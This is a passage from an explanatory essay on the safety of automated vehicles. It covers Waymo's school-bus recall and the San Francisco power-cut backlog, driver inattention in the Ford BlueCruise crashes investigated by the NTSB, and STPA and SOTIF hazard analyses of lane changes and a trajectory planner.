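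Waymo explained the cause in recall report 25E084, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. One part of the explanation was an old feature that kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is a sensible rule when a bus wants to pull out from the kerb. The other part was a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. It came with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Together they worked as follows:

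1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The new prediction method estimated what the bus and other road users intended to do.
3. From these predictions, the software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The old feature made the car drive on, to get out of the way.

Waymo gives no details of the second step. The new prediction method may have overestimated the chance that the bus was about to leave, making a waiting car appear to be blocking it. The old feature had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour. Without that feature, the cars would presumably have stayed stopped even with the new method, since the software would have had no reason to move them.

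Waymo added that the sensors and collision-avoidance software remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. This reduced the danger, since a car that detects a child can brake, and no collisions occurred. But a bus hides a child walking around its front until the child is almost in the next lane, so working sensors protect the child much less reliably than staying stopped does.

It is easy to see how testing could miss the problem. Developers can test a prediction method by comparing its forecasts with what other road users did next, and the new method may well have scored better than the old one. The hazard would appear only in a test of the complete software with a stopped school bus, and perhaps not every time. According to EVMagz, Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one encounter in a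 thousand goes wrong. The probability that a test of 200 encounters reveals nothing is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

while a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would illegally pass about three buses a week.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then drove on with the stop arm still extended. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why more cars were passing school buses and identified the interaction. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to correct the software without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo had received 12 citations that it linked to this behaviour. The recall covered 3,067 cars.

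After the correction, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo does not mention withdrawing the old feature or the new prediction method, so it seems to have kept both and changed how they work together. This is in effect an interlock, one of the simpler remedies that Dulac and colleagues prefer to redundancy.

### Violations after the correction

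The violations continued. In a letter now in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the company's software updates. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

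Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so some of these five cars may not have had it yet, but this delay cannot explain the violations in the new year. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the Austin total had reached 24 by 20 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its own investigation.

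The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating". Waymo told a local television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. That figure is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo, when it announced the recall, also said the corrections already made were sufficient.

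A different kind of mistake, a wrong answer from a remote agent, led to at least one of the later violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the agent answered and one behind the Waymo car.

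The car was right to stop, but its designers let a one-word answer override whatever had made it stop. The question also combined two points, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" is the correct answer if either is false, so the software could not determine which one the agent meant. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. Waymo could ask the two questions separately, or keep the car still whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm. The second rule would be safer for children, but it would leave a car stuck behind a parked bus with a broken arm, which is the kind of situation remote assistance exists to resolve. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised wider concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

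Some violations may also have occurred before the August release. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools recorded nine from May 2025 onward, and Waymo's engineers found the interaction while studying an increase in such events, which implies some had occurred earlier. The interaction therefore explains the rise in autumn 2025, but probably not every violation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA stated in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo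 said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

The correction could have made a large difference even if most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the correction was complete and 25 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after it, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three quarters. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. Even if the rate fell sharply, the later incidents would still need explaining. The NTSB is also still investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

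### The San Francisco power cut

The hazard around school buses arose inside each car, but cars can also create a hazard together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

A few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can usually cross without help. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request for remote staff to confirm its decision. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

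An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. In a fleet of 800 cars, each car sends one request for help an hour, and ten staff each take half a minute per answer. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute and receive about 13, so only about seven cars are waiting at any time. If each car instead needed help after every 20 minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue would grow until only 400 cars were moving, since those 400 would send the 20 requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 400 would be stopped in the road, each for about 20 minutes at a time. Tripling how often each car needs help would therefore raise the number of stopped cars from about seven to 400.

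It is reasonable for a car to request confirmation as a precaution, and for a company to employ more staff than an ordinary day requires. Together, these choices can still be dangerous, because stationary cars can block fire engines and ambulances during a power cut, when the city needs them most.

In Perrow's terms, a fleet is more tightly coupled than it looks, because cars that drive separately share a remote assistance team and usually the same software. According to Rivers, each of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Employing many more staff for rare emergencies would add redundancy, but Waymo chose mainly to loosen the coupling. Its update gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. People therefore make fewer checks, which is a loss if they are usually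 right, but the agent's answer in Austin three weeks later showed that such a check can also introduce a mistake.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Engineers often call hazards like these emergent, but they use the word in two ways. Leveson calls a property emergent if it arises from the interaction of components and belongs to the whole system. Safety is such a property, because nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve. Burton and McDermid, in their definition of a complex system, use the word more strictly, for behaviour that people would not predict even if they knew the parts and their interactions.

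The school-bus case meets Leveson's definition. The old feature did not cause the behaviour before August 2025, and the new prediction method would probably not have caused it without the old feature. Arguably, though, the parts were not really sound. A rule against holding up buses has a gap if it makes no exception for a bus that is letting children off, and the new predictions may have been wrong. ISO's term for this would be a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which is a fair description. But the gap had no known effect until Waymo changed the predictions. To find it earlier, a reviewer would have had to imagine how the old feature would behave with a program that did not yet exist.

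Burton and McDermid's condition is harder to apply. Waymo's engineers identified the interaction within weeks of the first known event, and a few sentences can explain it. Anyone who understood both programs could have predicted it if they had thought to ask about stopped school buses. Thinking to ask is difficult because software with 200 features has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three, and engineers would have to consider each of them in many traffic situations.

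Whether a hazard counts as emergent depends on how much knowledge the definition assumes. With complete knowledge of the software and the traffic, engineers could predict almost anything a car would do by simulating it, so hardly any behaviour would be emergent. If the definition means what engineers can realistically work out in advance, the school-bus hazard was emergent only until October 2025, although the cars did not change until November. Burton and McDermid connect complexity closely with uncertainty, so they probably mean something like the second reading. That reading is useful for measuring what engineers know, but it is an awkward way to classify hazards.

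Burton and McDermid also define a systemic failure as a failure of the whole system caused by its components' behaviours interacting with each other or with the system's surroundings. Their definition does not require the failure to be unpredictable, so the school-bus case fits. Mars Polar Lander fits too, and like the school-bus case it would not count as emergent in the strict sense, because engineers already knew that the leg sensors could give false signals. The San Francisco backlog also fits without being strictly emergent, because it could have been predicted with a short calculation of what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

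## People who rely on a system that is working

Most cars with automated steering depend on the driver, who at level 2 still has to watch the road. A hazard can therefore lead to an injury because the driver was looking at a phone, had dozed off or expected the car to brake by itself. This can happen even when every part of the car is working as designed, and the driver may be doing what many other people do.

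### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines misuse as using a system in a way the manufacturer did not intend. The term includes things people do not mean to do, such as falling asleep, and ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system.

Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. The driver's action is then a triggering condition, or part of one, just as fog might be. Indirect misuse reduces the chance of correcting the car's mistakes or makes an injury worse, but does not cause the hazardous behaviour itself. A driver who falls asleep while a hands-free level 2 system steers can no longer correct it, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt is likely to be hurt more badly in a crash.

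ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency includes both weaknesses that contribute to hazardous behaviour and weaknesses that leave a system unable to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or to detect and mitigate it. A driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect that the driver is asleep can therefore have a functional insufficiency, even though it has no influence on the steering.

ISO gives the example of a car with a level 2 motorway assistant and such a camera. Harm occurs only if three things coincide:

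1. A triggering condition activates a weakness in the car's sensing, and the car follows a wrong path.
2. The driver is inattentive and does not notice in time to correct it.
3. A second triggering condition activates a weakness in the camera, so the system does not detect the inattention in time.

ISO does not specify the triggering conditions, but worn lane markings could trigger the first weakness and the driver's sunglasses could trigger the second. Both weaknesses are single-point under ISO's definitions, because one leads directly to hazardous behaviour and the other directly to undetected misuse. In this example, however, neither can cause harm without the other.

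Suppose that the car takes a wrong path once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 10% of the time, and the camera misses 5% of that inattention. If these are independent, they coincide at a rate of

1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1/200,000,

or once in 200,000 hours. But drivers who have seen a car steer correctly for months may watch it less. If engineers halve the number of steering errors and drivers respond by looking away twice as often, the result is still once in 200,000 hours.

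### The person left to watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are badly placed to supervise machines. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

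Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Uber operator in Tempe, who was streaming a television show, had much the same job of watching for rare abnormalities.

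Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without practice, and the operator needs more skill than usual when something unusual is happening. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it, but a driver may have only seconds. Bainbridge thought that processes that can go wrong within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build them if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

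Bainbridge was mostly concerned with failures, and her main remedy for poor monitoring, the alarm, works less well when nothing has failed. A computer can sound an alarm when a sensor stops sending data, but nothing triggers one when the software misclassifies a stopped lorry as part of a bridge. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a car that has not detected an obstacle keeps driving as smoothly as before.

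### Mode confusion

A driver who is awake and looking at the road can still be wrong about what the car is doing. Researchers first studied this problem, called mode confusion, in aviation, where a pilot may believe the autopilot is managing the aircraft's altitude after it has switched to a different mode. In a car, the driver may think a function is on when it is off.

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch road authority, examines whether engineers can use ISO 21448 to assess human-machine interfaces (HMIs), such as a car's displays and warning sounds. It defines mode confusion as a mismatch between a user's mental model of a system and reality, and gives three causes. The driver may misperceive what the car is doing, for instance by thinking cruise control is slowing for traffic when the car is only losing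 speed on a hill. The driver may not know how the system works, and expect emergency braking for an animal when the system detects only vehicles. Or the driver may misjudge what the system's limits mean for safety, and look away without realising that the system cannot handle a complex merge.

The last cause is broad enough to include much ordinary overreliance. It seems more useful to keep the term for drivers who misunderstand the system's mode or abilities, because clearer displays and better instruction could help them. Those measures do little for a driver who understands the system and looks away anyway.

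Mode confusion is also hard to measure. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that a slow reaction might come from fatigue or inattention instead, and that drivers may misunderstand survey questions. They recommend combining several methods.

### How long it takes to take over

Takeover time is the time a driver needs to resume control after a request from the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover-time measurements, reports mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 82 metres in the average time and nearly 600 metres in the longest. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

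The type of hazard can affect how drivers take over more than distraction does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had each participant in a driving simulator take over for a moving pedestrian and for a crash blocking the road, with no other task, during a conversation and during a memory task. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians and responded faster and more steadily to crashes. The extra tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. People can talk or remember things while watching the road, but they can't do that while reading a screen, so these results don't show that phones are harmless.

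Participants in such experiments usually know that they will soon have to take over. In the simulator experiment of *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person took over nine times. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, with three beeps and a message on the windscreen. The 37 participants in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) had a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. These designs are good for comparing warnings, but they probably make drivers look better prepared than they would be after two uneventful hours on a motorway, with no warning.

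Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads. They collected 16,446 recordings, each 20 seconds long, from 364 drivers of cars with level 2 systems. They analyzed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle, and left out those for turns, lane changes and red lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so many drivers were evidently watching well enough to intervene without being asked.

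The danger often grew for a moment after drivers intervened. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some of this is unavoidable, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough. The figures therefore do not show that the drivers did worse than the automation would have.

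The recordings also include only occasions when the driver took over, so evidence about drivers who never look up comes mainly from crash investigations.

### From Autopilot to BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise and earlier ones involving Tesla's Autopilot. Both systems are level 2. The first fatal crash with partial automation that the agency investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot monitored driver engagement by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected that force for a total of 25 seconds. In a later crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

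The NTSB attributed all the earlier level 2 crashes it had investigated partly to inattention caused by overreliance on the automation. It asked manufacturers to detect inattention better and to prevent people from using these systems on unsuitable roads. Ford, which did not yet make such cars, later adopted both ideas. Its BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped motorways, and a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking.

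On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had swerved around it. The Ford's driver was looking at the car's central screen for directions to a charging station, and neither he nor the car braked before the impact at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The camera system recorded him during the last five seconds before the crash.

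| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Distance left at the start (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 |

Such short glances at the road are of little use when drivers don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. It also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which drivers took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances of less than 1.1 seconds. They had more collisions after the longer glances and none after the shorter ones.

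The cruise control was not supposed to brake for the Honda. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford designed it not to slow down for vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, because at long range the software may mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was also on and had no such speed cut-off, but it required the radar and camera together to detect an obstacle with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

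The driver-monitoring system had a five-second timer that restarted whenever the driver looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 of every 5.1 seconds, or 96% of the time, without a warning. The system rated the San Antonio driver as attentive in the five seconds before the crash. The camera tracked his eyes well enough, but Ford had specified a poor test of attention.

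Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, has a stricter rule. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when repeated glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. Four of those seconds came in the last five, so he would have reached the limit at least five seconds before impact, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds in between. Five seconds before impact, the car was 167 metres away, and with a two-second response and braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 147 metres to stop. But the driver had already been warned 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and had gone back to looking at the screen, so another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver.

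The other crash happened in Philadelphia early on 3 March 2024. A Mach-E travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) work zone hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of those two cars. The NTSB estimated that the Mach-E's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a photograph showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this in another Mach-E, the system recorded the test driver as looking at the road whenever he looked at the phone.

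The San Antonio crash closely resembles ISO's worked example. The car drove towards an obstacle without braking, the driver's inattention was indirect misuse, and weak monitoring let the inattention continue. In Philadelphia the driver arguably also contributed direct misuse, because she was travelling faster than the speed above which cruise control ignored stationary vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the warning and emergency braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. But Ford allowed hands-free cruising at up to 80 mph without requiring drivers to use the function that adjusts to speed limits, so it is debatable whether her speed went against the intended use.

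### Who is responsible for watching?

Ford's owner's manual is clear about the driver's duty: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." After the investigation, KTVZ reported, a Ford spokesperson noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That does not settle whether the design was safe. (One recorder in the San Antonio car did not save its data, so investigators do not know what the sensors detected there.)

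There is a good case for holding the drivers responsible. Both would have had time to react if they had been paying attention and, in the Philadelphia driver's case, keeping to the speed limit. The NTSB named their failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It also found that the San Antonio driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, so mode confusion is an unlikely explanation for that crash. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on the findings.

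The opposing view is that engineers have to design for inattention because they can predict it. Studies that the NTSB cites found that drivers are more likely to do other things when partial automation is on. In one study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who felt comfortable treating their cars as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. A gap that large suggests that design or marketing affects what drivers believe, although part of the gap may arise because different people choose different makes.

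ISO 21448 supports this view by requiring manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ford evidently foresaw inattention, since it fitted a camera to detect it. The benefit that might justify the risk is also uncertain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared older partially automated cars from two manufacturers with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and found that partial automation did not lower crash rates.

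*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's variability is an indispensable asset and should not be treated mainly as a liability. The driver who swerved around the Honda supports that argument, as do the thousands of takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded. People are useful in a level 2 car because they can deal with situations its designers did not cover. But they can do so only while they are paying attention, which is a reason to design the car to keep them attentive rather than assume they will be.

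For engineering decisions, the case for designing around inattention is stronger, because blaming a driver after a crash does not change how often the next driver will look away. It is harder to decide how much misuse a manufacturer has to plan for. ISO excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, and a manufacturer could argue that this includes holding a phone where the camera cannot detect it. The NTSB treats that behavior as misuse that monitoring should catch. Van der Ploeg and colleagues instead define abuse as use by someone incapable of driving when needed, which would cover a drunk driver regardless of intent.

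The frequency of a behaviour seems a better test than intent, because engineers can estimate how often drivers use phones but cannot observe their motives. The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed an ordinary car that night. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's own screen, which is a highly foreseeable form of misuse.

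## Finding these hazards by analysis

Manufacturers want to find gaps in specifications, weak perception and foreseeable misuse before a car goes on sale, but their older methods start from a failed part. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which describes work on a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental, explains that engineers use fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for causes that involve faults. They can also look for causes when nothing has failed by using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed.

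### A lane change in which nothing breaks

In an invented example, a level 3 car is driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) behind a lorry on a motorway. Its rear radar has a range of 100 metres. Before overtaking, the software checks that the radar detects nothing in the left lane. It switches on the indicator for three seconds, then steers across. When it checks, another car is just over 100 metres behind in the left lane, travelling at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), which is legal on some stretches of German motorway.

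If the automated car moved over at once, the other driver would have enough room. Suppose that this driver ignores the indicator, responds one second after the car starts to move across, and brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared. The speed difference is 20 metres per second, so until the speeds match the gap shrinks by

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 3) ≈ 87 metres.

But the gap shrinks to 40 metres during the three seconds of signalling. After the driver's one-second response, only 20 metres are left, and avoiding a collision takes braking of 20² / (2 × 20) = 10 metres per second squared, which is close to the most a good car can achieve on dry asphalt.

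An FMEA of the automated car's parts would list failures such as a radar that sends no data, a radar that reports a wrong distance, an indicator that does not light and a steering motor that sticks. A fault tree for "car moves into an occupied lane" would combine similar failures. Making all of them extremely rare would not prevent this near-collision, because the danger comes from the order in which working parts act, with the check taking place three seconds too early.

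In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace the problem to analysing a system's parts separately. This works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, and if feedback and other indirect interactions do not matter. In the example, the gap check and the indicator would each pass a separate test. An analyst could still enter "check performed too early" on an FMEA worksheet or in a fault tree, but a list of parts gives them no reason to think of it.

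### STPA step by step

The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses people want to avoid, such as death or injury, and the hazards that lead to them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly than ISO does, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. A hazard has to describe the whole system, so "brake failure" is not a hazard but a possible cause of one. They forbid the word "unsafe" in a hazard because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means, and they recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards.

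For the lane change, one hazard is that the car enters a space that another vehicle occupies or cannot avoid entering. Analysts negate each hazard to get a constraint, here that the car must not enter such a space. They can add another constraint in case the first is violated, for instance that the car must detect that it has begun to enter one and limit the harm.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, run downwards, and feedback runs upwards. In this car's diagram, the driver is at the top and can switch the system on or take over. The lane-change controller comes next, then the steering, brakes and indicators, with the moving car at the bottom. The radar and cameras supply the feedback. Each controller has rules for choosing commands and a process model, which is its information about the current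 state. In software, the process model might include a stored value such as "left lane free", while a person's process model is a mental model.

Just drawing the diagram can expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part. Uber's test cars had this problem because the brake module had no way to prioritize between commands from Uber's system and Volvo's.

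In the third step, analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. They go through four kinds of unsafe control action, which *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists for vehicles that coordinate their driving. Here are the four kinds for the command to change lanes.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The car stays in a lane that is about to end, although the next lane is free |
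| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The car moves over while another vehicle is alongside |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves over after an approaching vehicle has closed the gap |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops moving sideways while it is still between two lanes |

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or why the car might not carry out a safe one. Analysts check the control loop for missing or late feedback, an outdated process model, unsuitable rules and commands that have no effect. In one scenario for the third row of the table, the radar detects nothing within its range, and the controller stores the value "left lane free". The controller then signals for three seconds without updating this value. A faster vehicle comes within 40 metres, and the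 controller commands the steering because the stored value has not changed.

The loss of Mars Polar Lander has the same form. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) treats the false touchdown signal as the feedback and the computer's record that the lander was on the ground as the wrong process model.

The scenario leads to a requirement that the controller must repeat the check immediately before the car crosses the line, and must keep the car in its lane if crossing would force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. By the formula above, the radar's range of 100 metres is enough only for speed differences up to about 78 km/h, so it would still detect a car approaching at 200 km/h too late. The designers would need to extend the range or restrict where the system may change lanes.

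The failure-based analyses would produce different requirements, such as monitoring the radar's signal, fitting a second radar and checking that the steering responds. The car needs these too, and an STPA would include radar faults among its scenarios. But a second radar would not prevent this hazard, because it would also detect an empty lane three seconds too early.

### The American study of a level 3 system

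For NHTSA, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied STPA to a generic level 3 motorway system as part of the SOTIF process. They followed the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. The system used a camera, radar, satellite positioning and maps, and the study covered only keeping to the centre of a lane and changing lanes at constant speed. The losses were types of crash from the national database of fatal accidents. The analysis produced four hazards:

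- The car leaves its lane or the road while the system is on.
- It changes lanes into an obstructed or occupied space.
- It does not complete a lane change and stays between lanes.
- The system interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

To find unsafe control actions, Becker and colleagues combined each command with the circumstances that affect its safety. For a lane change, the next lane could have a clear space or a vehicle alongside, slightly ahead or slightly behind, and the car's own lane could be clear or have a vehicle ahead, which makes eight situations. They applied six guidewords to each situation, instead of the usual four kinds of unsafe control action, which gave 48 combinations to judge. The command to adjust the car's position within its lane has another eight situations, and the request for the driver to take over has nine. The three commands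 require 25 × 6 = 150 judgements, not counting the driver's actions. They then condensed the results with an algorithm that simplifies logical expressions.

The study identified 59 triggering events (the older term for triggering conditions) that arise from limits of the system. Of these, 20 concern the sensors and maps, 35 the software and 4 the system as a whole. Another 22 concern foreseeable misuse and the exchange of control between car and driver. Becker and colleagues also drew up five safety goals and 126 possible countermeasures.

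The crash database helped the analysts think of events that engineers might overlook. For example, a system that cannot detect the lane markings may follow the vehicle ahead, whose driver may swerve, as some drivers in the database did. As a countermeasure, the analysts suggested comparing that vehicle's path with roadside landmarks.

Becker, Yount and colleagues had already identified two of the four hazards, leaving the lane and interfering with another safety system, in an earlier functional-safety study of failures in automated lane centring. That study did not cover lane changes. It included one other hazard, an unexpected loss of lane centring, which requires an electronic failure. Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies therefore lead to much the same hazards for the vehicle, and engineers can use one list of hazards for both analyses. The causes differ, however. A team that stopped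 after the first study would know that the car must not leave its lane, but would have no reason to investigate skid marks that look like lane lines.

Many of the 59 entries are not conditions on the road. The entry saying that reflections or shadows may affect the camera describes a triggering condition in the present sense, but another, saying that the software may misjudge the free space in the next lane, describes what ISO would now call an output insufficiency. An appendix does, however, link the entries to road conditions. At least four entries also refer to a hazard numbered H6, which is not on the final list, probably because the analysts dropped two hazards. The slip is harmless, but it shows how hard it is to maintain links among hundreds of entries by hand.

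Becker and colleagues did no simulation or testing and offer their results as examples, so nobody knows how many of the events would cause trouble in a real car. ISO 23792-2 (ISO, 2026) now sets requirements and test procedures for lane changes by level 3 systems.

### One component in detail

Engineers can also apply the SOTIF process to a single program. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a trajectory planner, the software that computes a car's path and speed. This planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds it computes the best path for the next six seconds, and the car follows only the beginning of that path before a new one replaces it.

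The study used seven kinds of analysis that ISO 21448 recommends, including reviews of the operational design domain, the architecture, the algorithm and extreme values. It listed 40 triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies, several with variants. For example, drivers in a traffic jam on a German motorway have to leave a corridor for ambulances, and the planner could not do this.

A more mathematical weakness comes from the six-second horizon. If a stationary queue lies just beyond it, the planner takes no account of the queue, and the car may be going too fast to stop once it does. To be safe, the car must always be able to stop within six seconds, so its speed must not exceed

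maximum speed = available deceleration × 6 seconds.

At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this allows 151 km/h. But the original operating conditions included roads with a friction value as low as 0.15, where a car can slow by only about 1.5 metres per second squared and the limit is about 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach adopted the speed formula, proposed a higher minimum friction value and raised the lowest permitted temperature from −20 °C to 4 °C.

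They also redesigned the planner, adding a backup with a more accurate tyre model and eight driving modes, including one for ambulance corridors and one for wrong-way drivers. The planner now keeps the first 200 milliseconds of each path fixed, to prevent oscillations between it and the software that follows the path. At 130 km/h, this means the vehicle travels about 7 metres further before responding to a sudden obstacle. They accept this delay because human drivers take three to five times as long to react.

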